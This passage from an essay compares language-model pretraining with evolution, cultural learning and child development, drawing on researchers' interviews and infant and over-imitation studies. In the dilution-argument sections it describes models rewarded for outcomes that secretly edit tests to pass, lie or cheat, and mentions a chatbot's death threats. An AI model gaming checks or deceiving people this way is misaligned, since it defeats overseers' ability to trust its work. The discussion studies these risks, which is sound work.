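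The reply from function works well for Karpathy's question of how to get a network to the point where it can learn from rewards. It helps less with how a reward would change a model's values, because that depends on what the starting point contains, and a newborn brain and a base model contain very different things.

### A model that inherits only the ability to learn

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich have built something closer to a newborn's inheritance. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million parameters, and nobody trained it on a word of human text. Its training data came from random programs, which they call synthetic languages, and each one was made in the same way:

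1. A generator draws a small network of 8 to 32 nodes at random. Each node holds a number between −1 and 1, and a randomly chosen formula updates that number from the values of a few other nodes. Some nodes change at every step and others only every second, fourth or later step, which creates patterns over long stretches.
2. The generator runs this network forward. At each step it checks whether each of the first eight nodes is in the lower or upper half of its range. Eight such answers make one byte, with 256 possible values, and that byte is the next "letter" of the language.
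3. The language model predicts each byte from the ones before it, and training adjusts its weights with the usual next-token loss.
4. The generator discards that language and draws a new one for the next sequence.

Training covered 150 billion bytes, in sequences that grew from about a thousand bytes to about a million. No language came up twice, so memorising one was useless. The model could reduce its loss only by inferring from the preceding bytes what kind of process was producing them.

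The ideal way to do this is Bayesian inference, which weights each possible language by how well it explains the sequence so far and then averages their predictions. Suppose there were only two languages, equally likely at first, one producing the letter A 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The predicted chance of an A would start at 60 per cent. After one A, the weight on the first language would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the predicted chance of another A would also be 75 per cent. After three As in a row, the weight would be about 96 per cent. The real model approximates this over an endless range of languages.

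The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A model with no idea what comes next needs eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, this one needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. That is as if it were choosing among two to five equally likely bytes instead of 256. (The figures are not directly comparable between languages, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one.)

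When given numerals, the model learned to count and compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97 per cent of the time when one was half the other, and 68 per cent of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. People comparing digits also do worse when the numbers are close.

At two bytes per parameter, the Prior-Fitted Language Model would take up about 590 megabytes, less than a human genome. It inherits an ability to learn from a sequence, but its weights contain nothing about promises, politeness or cruelty. It could learn to predict how people react to a broken promise only from the text in front of it, and it would lose that lesson when the text was gone. A base model has such lessons in its weights before its first conversation. If the Prior-Fitted Language Model is a fair picture of inheritance, a base model has both an inherited ability to learn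 and a long education.

It resembles some parts of inheritance more than others. The same weights also compress computer code, piano music and proteins better than standard compression programs do, so the model has a general expectation of structure, not anything as specific as Chomsky's framework for grammar. It also predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models, and its million bytes amount to only about 200,000 English words, far fewer than a child hears. Human text did influence the model indirectly, because the researchers chose the generator's settings by how well the trained model did on real languages. That resembles Byrnes's description of evolution as a search over the conditions for learning.

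### Experiments that pass on a starting point

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tried to pass on the results of learning in a highly compressed form. They trained a small GPT-2-type network, with 124 million weights, on about 4 billion tokens of web text. They then deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero and reset each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign. The next generation started from the result and went through the same process. After six generations, a quarter of the weights remained. By a simple count, recording which connections survive and their signs takes about 16 megabytes, compared with about 250 for the full set of weights. That is still roughly one bit for each original weight, far more than a genome could encode for each synapse in a brain.

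They started a new model with this wiring diagram, or connectome, and trained it on 100 million different tokens, roughly the number a child hears by the age of ten. One comparison model had equally sparse wiring chosen at random, and another was an ordinary dense network with random weights. The model with the inherited wiring predicted text best, although it had a quarter as many active weights as the dense one, and it also did better on two multiple-choice tests. The model with random wiring came last, so sparseness alone was no advantage. In an exploratory run, a larger network with inherited wiring trained on 100 million tokens and roughly matched the original design trained on the full 4 billion.

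A small inheritance can therefore save a lot of data, which supports the idea that models need trillions of tokens because pretraining stands in for evolution. But the inherited wiring came from human text, and each generation passed on a compressed record of what earlier models had learned. Quintin Pope would call this kind of transmission culture. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the advantage came from English grammar, facts, or faster learning in general.

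Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez separated inheritance from learning more strictly in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), which eLife published as a reviewed preprint in 2026. They briefly trained each network in a population on a task, then scored its performance. The best networks became parents, but their offspring received the weights the parents had before that training, with small random changes. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well, without passing on anything they had learned.

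On one task, a network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks managed about 5 steps without further training, no better than untrained ones. But their choices of left or right agreed with those of successful networks more often than chance would predict. In a second task, networks learned facts such as that a canary can fly. Starting from scratch, a network took an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy. After 4,000 generations of selection, networks were still no better at the task before training, but they needed only 148 passes on average, so they learned about 11 times as fast.

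This is the clearest example of evolution as the choice of a starting condition, and it fits Patel's point that evolution supplies a way to learn rather than the knowledge itself. It is also a small example. The networks evolved on the same task they later learned, so the result doesn't show that they became better learners in general. The method also used far more training than it saved. Selection took about 40 million training passes, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network, to save about 1,450. This makes Karpathy's case for a substitute look stronger.

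### What evolution supplied and text prediction did not

These experiments all concern the ability to predict or carry out a task, but evolution also gave animals drives and emotions. Karpathy lists some of them in *The space of minds* (2025): self-preservation, fear, anger, disgust, status-seeking, social bonds, curiosity and play. Language models are instead shaped first to predict text, then to earn rewards on tasks, and increasingly to win the average user's approval. Karpathy told Patel that developers have probably not reproduced the ancient parts of the brain behind emotion and instinct.

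Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro agree that training on text produces no survival instinct or desires, and conclude that models can only simulate having purposes. That conclusion suits a base model better than one that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks. Their essay also blurs the analogy by calling the network's architecture a "digital genome", because training doesn't change the architecture the way evolution changes genomes.

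For questions about values, the missing drives matter more than the differences in storage or speed. In Byrnes's account, a newborn has innate drives and no norms. A base model has learned many norms from text, but its training included no step meant to supply drives. Karpathy, who calls language models ghosts, thinks developers might make them more like animals over time. A developer who rewards a model for making people feel better would be deliberately trying to add, after the model has learned norms, a drive that natural selection gave humans before they learned any.

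## The case that pretraining has no counterpart in human development

Pretraining resembles cultural learning in what it stores, and it resembles evolution in that it happens before the learner receives any reward. Because each comparison fits only partly, some researchers doubt that pretraining corresponds to any one stage of human development. Dario Amodei places it between evolution and learning, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it has no human analogue. Steven Byrnes goes furthest, arguing that pretraining turns observation into behaviour by a mechanism that human brains lack.

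### Between evolution and learning

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei discussed with Patel the puzzle that models need far more text than any person does, yet adapt quickly to whatever is in their context once trained. He suggested that the phases of a model's learning fall between those of human adaptation, which he ranks from evolution, through long-term and short-term learning, to immediate reaction. A network starts without a brain's inherited structure, so pretraining has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and learning on the spot, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning.

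Amodei puts reinforcement learning in the same place on his scale as pretraining, so rewarding a model for making people feel better would be partly like raising a child and partly like breeding a kinder species.

Patel asked why companies train models on so many separate skills, such as using Slack, if a model can pick things up in context. Amodei answered that the companies want breadth and don't expect to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. Amodei saw GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web, continue a list of house sizes and prices roughly in proportion, though it hadn't been trained on that exact task. He expects broad reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way. His argument is about abilities, and he didn't extend it to values. He said he didn't know the full answer to the puzzle.

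In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Patel that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. Patel offered the two usual comparisons, a person's first 15 years or so and three billion years of evolution. Sutskever replied that pretraining is meant to play both roles, but with big differences. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

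Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people something that pretraining doesn't give models. He had read about a man who stopped feeling emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate, solved small puzzles and seemed fine on tests. But he took hours to decide which socks to wear, and he made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever connects this to the value function in reinforcement learning, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded the ways emotions adjust people's value function. When Patel asked whether pretraining might supply the same thing implicitly, Sutskever said that it could, but that this wasn't obvious.

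Sutskever's half-remembered account of one patient is weak evidence. An injury that removes emotion may also damage planning or attention in ways that small puzzles don't reveal. Still, if he has the case right, someone can describe a sensible choice and be unable to make one. A base model has the opposite profile, since it can write out a sensible person's choice whether or not it has anything that functions as emotion. Byrnes's account of pretraining explains how it can do this.

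### How a prediction becomes an action

A model trained on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" will give "Paris" a high probability after the first five words. When a user later types those words, software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, and the model answers "Paris". The probability the model learned as a prediction now determines its output, so the model does what it has learned to expect. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

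A child who hears the word "Paris" also learns to expect a sound. But to say the word, the child has to move lips, tongue and larynx, and hearing the sound doesn't show the child how to move them. Richard Sutton uses this example in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Javed, who founded the start-up Oak Lab with Sutton, adds that even copying Sutton's mouth movements perfectly would fail, because the same movements would make a different sound in a different mouth.

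People do imitate each other, but Byrnes says they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model will continue a page by either person in that person's style without any such motive. In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that this "true imitative learning" does not exist in the biological world.

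Karl Friston's theory of the brain, active inference, comes closer to pretraining than Byrnes's does. It holds that the brain moves an arm by predicting how the movement will feel, and that reflexes then make the prediction come true. But those predictions are about one's own body, and watching someone else's arm doesn't supply them. So even on Friston's theory, a person has to translate what they see into something they can do.

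Byrnes connects this mechanism to the word "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fabrications, such as invented book titles. Byrnes thinks the word suits a base model rather well, because the model's output is roughly a prediction of its input. Critics of the term say "confabulation" would be more accurate.

### The man in the queue

Byrnes uses an example to show that people can learn from others without wanting to copy them. You see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. After a few minutes he gets an ice cream, and nobody minds that he is there. You have learned what Ahmed wanted and what would happen if you joined the queue. But this gives you no reason to join it unless you already like ice cream.

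A person with no social drives could understand Ahmed's thoughts and feelings and still not see his joining the queue as an invitation to join it too. To that person, Ahmed's wishes would be useful facts, as a deer's fears are to a hunter who wants to kill it.

If Ahmed looks sad, most people feel sorry for him, and if they look down on him, they may think less of the ice cream. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives. He thinks they come so easily that people mistake them for part of observation, and then assume that any intelligent observer would have them.

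Suppose a base model trains on thousands of stories in which people see an ice cream van on a hot day and join the queue. It learns to continue such stories with somebody joining the queue. If a developer then uses the model to control a character in a simulated street, the character will probably join the queue too. The model has never tasted ice cream, and on Byrnes's account it needs no wish to fit in. A person would need one or the other to go from seeing people queue to joining them.

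Byrnes adds two qualifications. Models don't always generalise from human behaviour as a person would; his example is the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Training text is also a poor sample of what people do, since much of it is fiction or raw data.

### Approval-seeking that models copy

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes explains the approval-seeking that models show as a result of learning to predict human writing. By his account, most of the people who wrote that text have approval reward. They seek credit, avoid blame and take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Suppose a diarist finds a wallet on an empty beach, posts it back to its owner and feels quietly pleased. To continue such diaries well, a model has to predict the pleasure as well as the wallet's return.

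In Byrnes's account, people have a drive for approval before they learn norms, and a child picks up norms partly because other people's approval feels good. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people who care about approval, but it adds no reward signal for approval. Praise triggers that reward in a person and changes what they will want to do next time. A chatbot with fixed weights responds to praise by writing what a pleased person would write, but the praise does not train it.

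Byrnes nevertheless finds some reassurance in the fact that current models copy human behaviour. People who write kindly are rarely doing so as the first step of a plan to betray someone, so a model that copies them will rarely be planning betrayal either. He thinks the model also acquires human-like desires and habits, because these underlie the behaviour of the people it copies.

Researchers who expect alignment to be hard reply that this approval-like behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side in *6 reasons*, because he doesn't expect language models to become generally intelligent.

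### How much reward adds to what a model has copied

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's behaviour, later rewards mostly select among things the model can already do. Byrnes illustrates this with percentages, which he describes as somewhat made up, for the chance that a model will correctly answer a difficult proof question. The table's last column converts them into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

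| Stage | Chance of a correct proof (invented) | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After outcome reward | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the 164 bits, which is close to the 99 per cent that Byrnes attributes to imitation. But counting in bits favours pretraining, because every step from gibberish to grammatical English counts. A mathematician who wants a proof would care more about the last row, where the success rate rises from one attempt in 100 to almost one in three.

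Byrnes also has some evidence that doesn't depend on invented numbers. He told Shapira about a paper in which models trained with outcome reward usually found answers that the original model could also find in a thousand tries. Picking the best of a thousand attempts amounts to about ten bits of information. He wasn't sure how far to trust such papers, since researchers outside the big companies may not know the latest methods.

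The amount of computation used in each kind of training is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's weights. Sutskever told Patel, based on what people say on Twitter, that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. But most of that computation goes into generating attempts. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that outcome reward provides about one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. Byrnes concludes that outcome reward probably changes the weights much less than pretraining does, though he says this could stop being true if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough.

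### The dilution argument

Outcome reward might change a model's character even if it adds few bits of information. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shares after pretraining are 60, 6 and 34 per cent. Developers then train the model on the judgments of raters, who prefer nice answers but can't tell lasting kindness from the treacherous kind. Both kinds grow at the expense of the rest, perhaps to 90 and 9 per cent, so lasting kindness is still ten times as common as the treacherous kind.

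Outcome reward, by contrast, favours whatever succeeds. If a coding test checks only that a program passes, a model that secretly edits the test gets as much reward as one that fixes the program, and more than one that tries honestly and fails. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share and shrink everything else. He bases this partly on the general argument that a learner rewarded only for results has no reason to be kind, and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models.

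He compares the effect to an exchange rate, with developers trading some of a model's kindness for competence. Some of the early loss of kindness came from faulty tests that models could pass by cheating, which developers can fix. He doesn't know whether the loss could ever fall to zero. By early 2026, he thought the companies had learned to limit the damage from the fairly small amount of outcome reward they were using.

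Byrnes worries more about models that go far beyond human knowledge. A data centre full of brilliant models working on new sciences for a hundred years would have nothing to imitate, because nobody has written the textbooks of those sciences. The models would have to keep changing their weights, and they would need some way to decide which changes to keep. If they kept the changes that led to good results, the inclinations they took from human text would influence them a little less with each round. Byrnes expects that using any other test would make them worse at the work.

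A good reply to this is that reward can strengthen only what a model tries, and a model that starts out kind will seldom try treachery. Shapira put a similar view to Byrnes on behalf of more optimistic researchers, who expect a friendly model to keep rejecting harmful ways of reaching its goals even as it becomes more capable. Byrnes agrees that a cautious developer can make some progress by adding a little outcome reward to a model that mostly imitates. But he doubts that the model's original character would survive once it had rethought most of what it knew.

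Developers can also keep rewarding kindness while they reward results, whereas in Byrnes's sequence outcome reward comes last and is the only reward at that stage. Byrnes predicts the direction of the change but not its rate. Measuring the rate would require comparing how a model treats people before and after outcome training, preferably on tasks where treating them well gives the model a worse result.

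### Sutton's objection to learning from text

Sutton, too, denies that pretraining has a counterpart in nature, but his concern is intelligence, and he compares models with animals in general. He told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* in September 2025 that supervised learning, in which a learner is given examples of the correct output, doesn't happen in nature. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the correct movements. In his view, animals learn by trial and error and by predicting what will happen next. Squirrels learn without school, and he considers school too recent and too specific to humans to be the basis for a theory.

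Patel objected that people learn a lot by copying. He cited Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason it all out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

They disagreed more sharply over whether text can give a model a prior, meaning a reasonable first guess that experience then corrects. Sutton said it can't, because a prior has to be a guess that can turn out true or false. In his view, pretraining doesn't define a right thing to say, only what some writer said next, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward.

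This is a fair description of a base model by itself, but it applies much less once a developer adds a reward. If a base model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, a proof checker can supply the truth that Sutton asks for. The model can produce that rare success, which the developer can then reward, because of what it learned from text. In his later reflections, Patel pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody knew how to reach that standard by reinforcement learning from scratch.

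Sutton answered in the interview that maths is a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. Kindness is more like the physical world, since no checker can compute how a remark will affect a grieving stranger.

Sutton sounded more accommodating when he spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2026. He called learning from others extremely important and said prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". He still complained that a language model's weights stop changing when people start using it.

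The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, agrees with Sutton that nature doesn't supply labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct something very similar. If a brain predicts its next sensation, the sensation that arrives serves as the correct answer. Dopamine signals in mammals also track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as a machine learning method that Sutton helped develop does. Both proposals remain controversial. If they are right, pretraining's way of learning has a counterpart in the brain. But that would not answer Byrnes, who accepts that brains learn by prediction and denies only that a brain's prediction of what somebody else will do turns directly into doing it.

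### Patel's reply that imitation shades into reinforcement

In the interview with Sutton, Patel called next-token prediction "very short-horizon RL". The model predicts a token and immediately gets feedback on the prediction, like a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong. On this view, imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, with pretraining at the end where each episode lasts a single token.

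The mathematics partly supports Patel. Suppose a model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability it gave the correct token. Ordinary pretraining moves the weights along the gradient of log *p*, the direction in which log *p* rises fastest. The simplest reinforcement learning method moves them, on average, along *p* times that gradient. Learning from reward is therefore 60 per cent as fast as pretraining when *p* is 60 per cent, and a thousand times slower when *p* is 0.1 per cent. The difference arises because the model learns from reward only when it guesses the correct token, while pretraining supplies that token every time.

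The comparison leaves out how an action affects what happens next. As Sutton told Patel, a model in pretraining doesn't influence the tokens it predicts. In a long task, however, each step changes the situation for the next, so a model can reach a rewarded result by a route that no person has taken. Training that rewards a model for matching human writing one token at a time reinforces betrayal only where the writing contains it, but a reward at the end of a long task can reinforce betrayal that no writer thought of. Patel's continuum is therefore compatible with Byrnes's dilution argument, and suggests that the danger grows gradually as episodes get longer.

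Patel doesn't claim that pretraining reproduces human learning. Like Karpathy, he uses the analogy of planes and birds, in his case to compare training on text with the way people learn a culture. He also notes that evolution and AI developers work in opposite orders. Evolution produced agents that pursue rewards and can choose when to imitate, while developers start with a pure imitator and hope that enough reinforcement learning will turn it into a coherent agent with goals.

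He thinks human data can be a useful stage even if later systems do without it. AlphaGo was first trained on human games and was already better than any human player. AlphaZero later learned Go without human games, and it was stronger than AlphaGo and used much more computation.

### Byrnes's forecast about general intelligence

Byrnes also predicts that language models will never reach general intelligence. That prediction could be wrong even if his analysis of pretraining is right, and vice versa.

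To explain the forecast, Byrnes asked Shapira to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. Byrnes doesn't think the models would, because their new ideas would stay in the context window, and most of a model's knowledge has to be in its weights. A model might arrive at a new mathematical concept, he said, but it couldn't play with that concept for months and then build on it. He sees the same limit in everyday skills, such as getting better at packing groceries with practice. He conceded that if he had been asked to guess in advance, he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can already do.

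Sutton argued more bluntly in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026).

Reasoning models already do some of what Sutton says generative AI can't. Byrnes told Shapira that outcome reward leads these models to notice when an approach isn't working and try another, which requires some evaluation of their own output. They also reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems that were new to them.

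Byrnes's forecast is harder to test, because he had allowed for new concepts and doubted only that models could keep building on them. Nobody has run anything like the sealed box. Byrnes doesn't count the Olympiad results against his forecast, because people have published tens of thousands of such problems and the techniques for solving them are limited. The length of the tasks that models can finish is better evidence. Byrnes told Shapira that language models are much better at what people do in minutes or perhaps hours than at what takes them days, weeks or months. Shapira had already cited measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, which put the length at several hours and perhaps as many as fourteen. Each increase makes the forecast less likely to be right, though finishing a long task is not the same as building a new field of knowledge on one's own ideas.

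If Byrnes's forecast about language models' abilities is wrong, his analysis of pretraining could still be right, and the dilution argument would become more urgent. He says that language models could become superintelligent only through far more selection for competence, with far less influence from human text. On his account, that training would also remove more of the kindness they had copied.

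## Whether absorbing a culture requires social drives

In Byrnes's account, people need a reason to follow a norm they observe, just as someone who sees others queue for ice cream needs a reason to join them. On this view, a child who notices that the family says grace before eating starts saying it because a parent's approval feels good or because an admired cousin says it. If children adopt norms only because innate drives make them want to, a model without those drives could learn everything a culture says about grace or honesty without being enculturated as a child is.

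Alternatively, children may copy the people around them mainly because that is how they learn, much as they pick up an accent, and approval may matter less. If so, pretraining leaves out less of what makes a child a member of a culture. The evidence is indirect, since researchers cannot remove a child's social drives, but it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that imitation plays only a small part in how children learn.

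### Copying steps that do nothing

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed 3- and 4-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which is sensible if you can't see how the box works. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless steps but the children kept doing them. Psychologists call this habit over-imitation, and Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues review 54 studies of it in *‘Over-imitation’*.

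Adults also copy useless steps, and not only in laboratories. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten and colleagues had a stranger open a puzzle box at a zoo, in front of visitors who didn't know they were in an experiment. Of the 100 people who watched, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 who tried the box without a demonstration did anything similar.

One explanation of over-imitation involves no social drive. Derek Lyons and colleagues proposed that children automatically take a deliberate action to be necessary, so they over-imitate because they misunderstand how the box works. In their experiment, 5-year-olds copied useless actions on a second container when a bridge joined it to the one with the reward. When the bridge was broken, so that the actions couldn't help, they hardly copied them. But the children were alone, and the researchers had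 told them not to do anything silly or extra. In other studies, where the experimenter stayed in the room, children did copy actions that never touched the box.

Some children copy actions that they know are pointless. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects that they were unlikely to misunderstand. Over-imitation rose with age, and the children who copied a useless action were more likely to call it silly afterwards.

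Children also adjust to whoever is present. In a 2011 experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, children watched two adults open a box, one of whom added useless steps, and then one adult left. The children opened the box the way the remaining adult had.

That looks like a wish to fit in or to please, but an audience isn't always necessary. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and colleagues, 5-year-olds were alone with the box and were told they could get the reward however they liked. They still performed the useless steps that a friendly adult had shown them, even after a second adult, who ignored the children, had demonstrated the quick way. Byrnes can explain this too, because in his theory imagined approval also feels good. But his theory is hard to test by removing the audience, because it fits the results either way.

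Studies of autistic children offer some further support for a social motive. A meta-analysis found that they imitate less than other children on average but are just as good at reaching a demonstrated goal in their own way, and they often imitate when researchers reward them for it. The results on over-imitation are mixed. Hoehl and colleagues list two studies that found no difference between autistic and other children, and others that found autistic children copied less.

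Culture also affects overimitation. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, studied the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm, in the Central African Republic. They recruited 28 Aka and 29 Ngandu children aged 4 to 7, and 14 Aka adults. A local man showed about two-thirds of each group how to get bubble gum out of a box in six steps, the first four of which were useless. Among those who got the gum, 60 per cent of the Aka children did it their own way instead of imitating him, compared with 15 per cent of the Ngandu children and 11 per cent of the Aka adults.

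These percentages come from no more than 20 people in each group, and earlier studies of San and Aboriginal Australian children found as much over-imitation as in Brisbane. Still, Aka children grow up to be competent members of Aka society, so a child can apparently absorb a culture without copying every pointless step at age five. Western studies of toddlers suggest the same, because 23-month-olds copied almost no useless steps even though they had been learning their parents' language for some time.

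### Whom children copy and whom they correct

A learner who copied everybody equally would pick up a lot of bad habits, but children are selective. In a 2012 study by Lara Wood and colleagues, 5-year-olds watched a video of an adult or a child using a box. They copied more useless steps from the adult, but the person's claim to know how the box worked made no difference. With a more playful task, they were as likely to copy another child. Children do pay attention to accuracy when they have evidence of it. In a 2005 study by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, 4-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly.

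*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children at first copied kind and unkind people equally, and favoured the kind person's method only once they knew that there was more than one way to do the task. Liking seems to affect the choice between methods more than the first impulse to copy. This is some evidence against the view that children copy only people whose approval they want, though a general wish to get along with adults could still motivate them.

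Children also expect other people to follow what they have learned. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a view that children take a demonstration to show how everyone ought to do something, and so see leaving out a step as a mistake. In several experiments, preschool children protested when a puppet left out a useless step, or called the puppet's way incorrect. They protested more when the adult had introduced the actions as a convention, such as by naming the activity. They could also weigh one norm against another. When the useless step made the experimenter lose a valued object, children copied it less, and they judged the puppet differently for doing it or leaving it out.

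A wish to be liked by the adult can explain why a child copies a useless step, but it doesn't obviously explain why the child corrects a puppet that breaks a rule. Byrnes thinks it can, because people can tell off a rule-breaker to show those they admire that they support the rule. A reader objected that this works only where people already take punishment as a sign of commitment, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people get angry at anyone who makes their life worse, and that others learn to read this anger as a sign of what a person cares about. The reply is plausible, but the puppet experiments don't test it. They show that small children treat norms as binding on others, but not which drive, if any, makes them do so.

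### Whether infants begin with a preference for helpers

Children might not need to learn all their norms if they were born preferring kindness. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in infants aged 6 and 10 months. They showed the infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, 26 out of 28 chose the helper. The result was widely cited as evidence for an inborn moral sense.

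Later attempts to replicate the finding that infants prefer helpers had mixed results. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took detailed advice from Hamlin and used animated videos. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

The largest attempt came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that study infants. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Kelsey Lucca and colleagues report that 37 laboratories tested hundreds of infants, aged roughly 5 to 10 months, with the hill scene. About half chose the helper. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

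McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the cause in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the network's first decade. All 37 laboratories used one method, so the hill scene itself could be the cause, and the COVID-19 pandemic may have affected the infants in unknown ways. Hamlin co-wrote that review and also the study with the best recent evidence on the other side. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants over Zoom with puppets that either returned a dropped ball or took it away. The infants looked more at puppets that always helped than at puppets that always hindered. But when a puppet hindered first and then helped four times, or the reverse, the infants showed no preference for the more helpful one. Woo and colleagues add that pooled estimates across the published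 literature still favour a preference for kind characters.

Pooled estimates depend on the quality of the studies they combine, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect. Even if the preference is real at 11 months, infants that age could have learned it from being fed and comforted by people, and looking at a helpful puppet is very different from wanting to help. The replication therefore removes the best-known evidence for an inborn moral preference, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

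The failed replication weakens Byrnes's account less, because his sympathy and approval rewards train a child over years and don't require a baby to judge a stranger's conduct. If anything, the result fits a theory in which genes supply such reward signals and the child has to learn what counts as helping.

### Evolved biases or learned habits

Joseph Henrich and Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, both think that cultural learning rests on evolved social tendencies. Henrich thinks natural selection favoured people who copied selectively, mainly from skilled or widely admired people and from what most people around them did. Tomasello puts more weight on a motive to share goals and attention with others, which leads children to care about how "we" do things.

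The contrast between children and chimpanzees in the transparent-box experiment supports Tomasello. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a critique of this theory, accepts that apes don't over-imitate and calls this probably the theory's strongest claim. But a difference between species doesn't show which inherited trait explains it. That trait might be a social motive or a greater capacity to learn from a social upbringing.

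Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues for something closer to the second in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She thinks people learn to imitate, as they learn to read. A baby can't see its own face, but in Heyes's account it can still learn to connect the sight of a smile with the movements that produce one. The baby smiles, a parent smiles back, and after many repetitions the sight and the movement become linked. Mirrors and clapping games help in the same way. People also learn rules about whom to copy, such as asking a teenager about a new phone, and can often state them. Genes still contribute fairly general traits: powerful learning and memory, attention to faces and voices, and more tolerance of other people's company than chimpanzees have.

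The Aka results fit Heyes's view well, since over-imitation should vary between peoples if it depends on upbringing. But they don't refute Henrich's, since he expects evolved tendencies to develop differently in different societies. Berl and Hewlett warn against calling over-imitation universal when researchers have tested so few societies.

If Henrich and Tomasello are right, a text-trained model has the products of evolved biases without the biases themselves. Its training text records whom people admired and what the majority did, so the model can predict that people will defer to a famous surgeon. But the next-token loss gives the surgeon's words no more weight than a crank's, except where developers have chosen or repeated some texts more than others. A child with a prestige bias gives more weight to some people from the start, and so learns different things from the same surroundings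 than it would without the bias.

Heyes's view is more favorable to the cultural reading. If people learn the machinery of cultural learning from other people, there is less reason to think that a machine needs an evolved version of it. Text contains plenty of advice about whom to trust, and a model can learn that advice like any other content. But much of the learning Heyes describes happens face to face, for example with a parent who smiles back, and text only describes those interactions. Her theory also holds that babies inherit some sociability. A baby that found faces dull and company unpleasant would learn far less from other people. Pretraining doesn't depend on such a motive, because developers supply the text whether or not anything in the model seeks it out.

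### People who know the norms and are little moved by them

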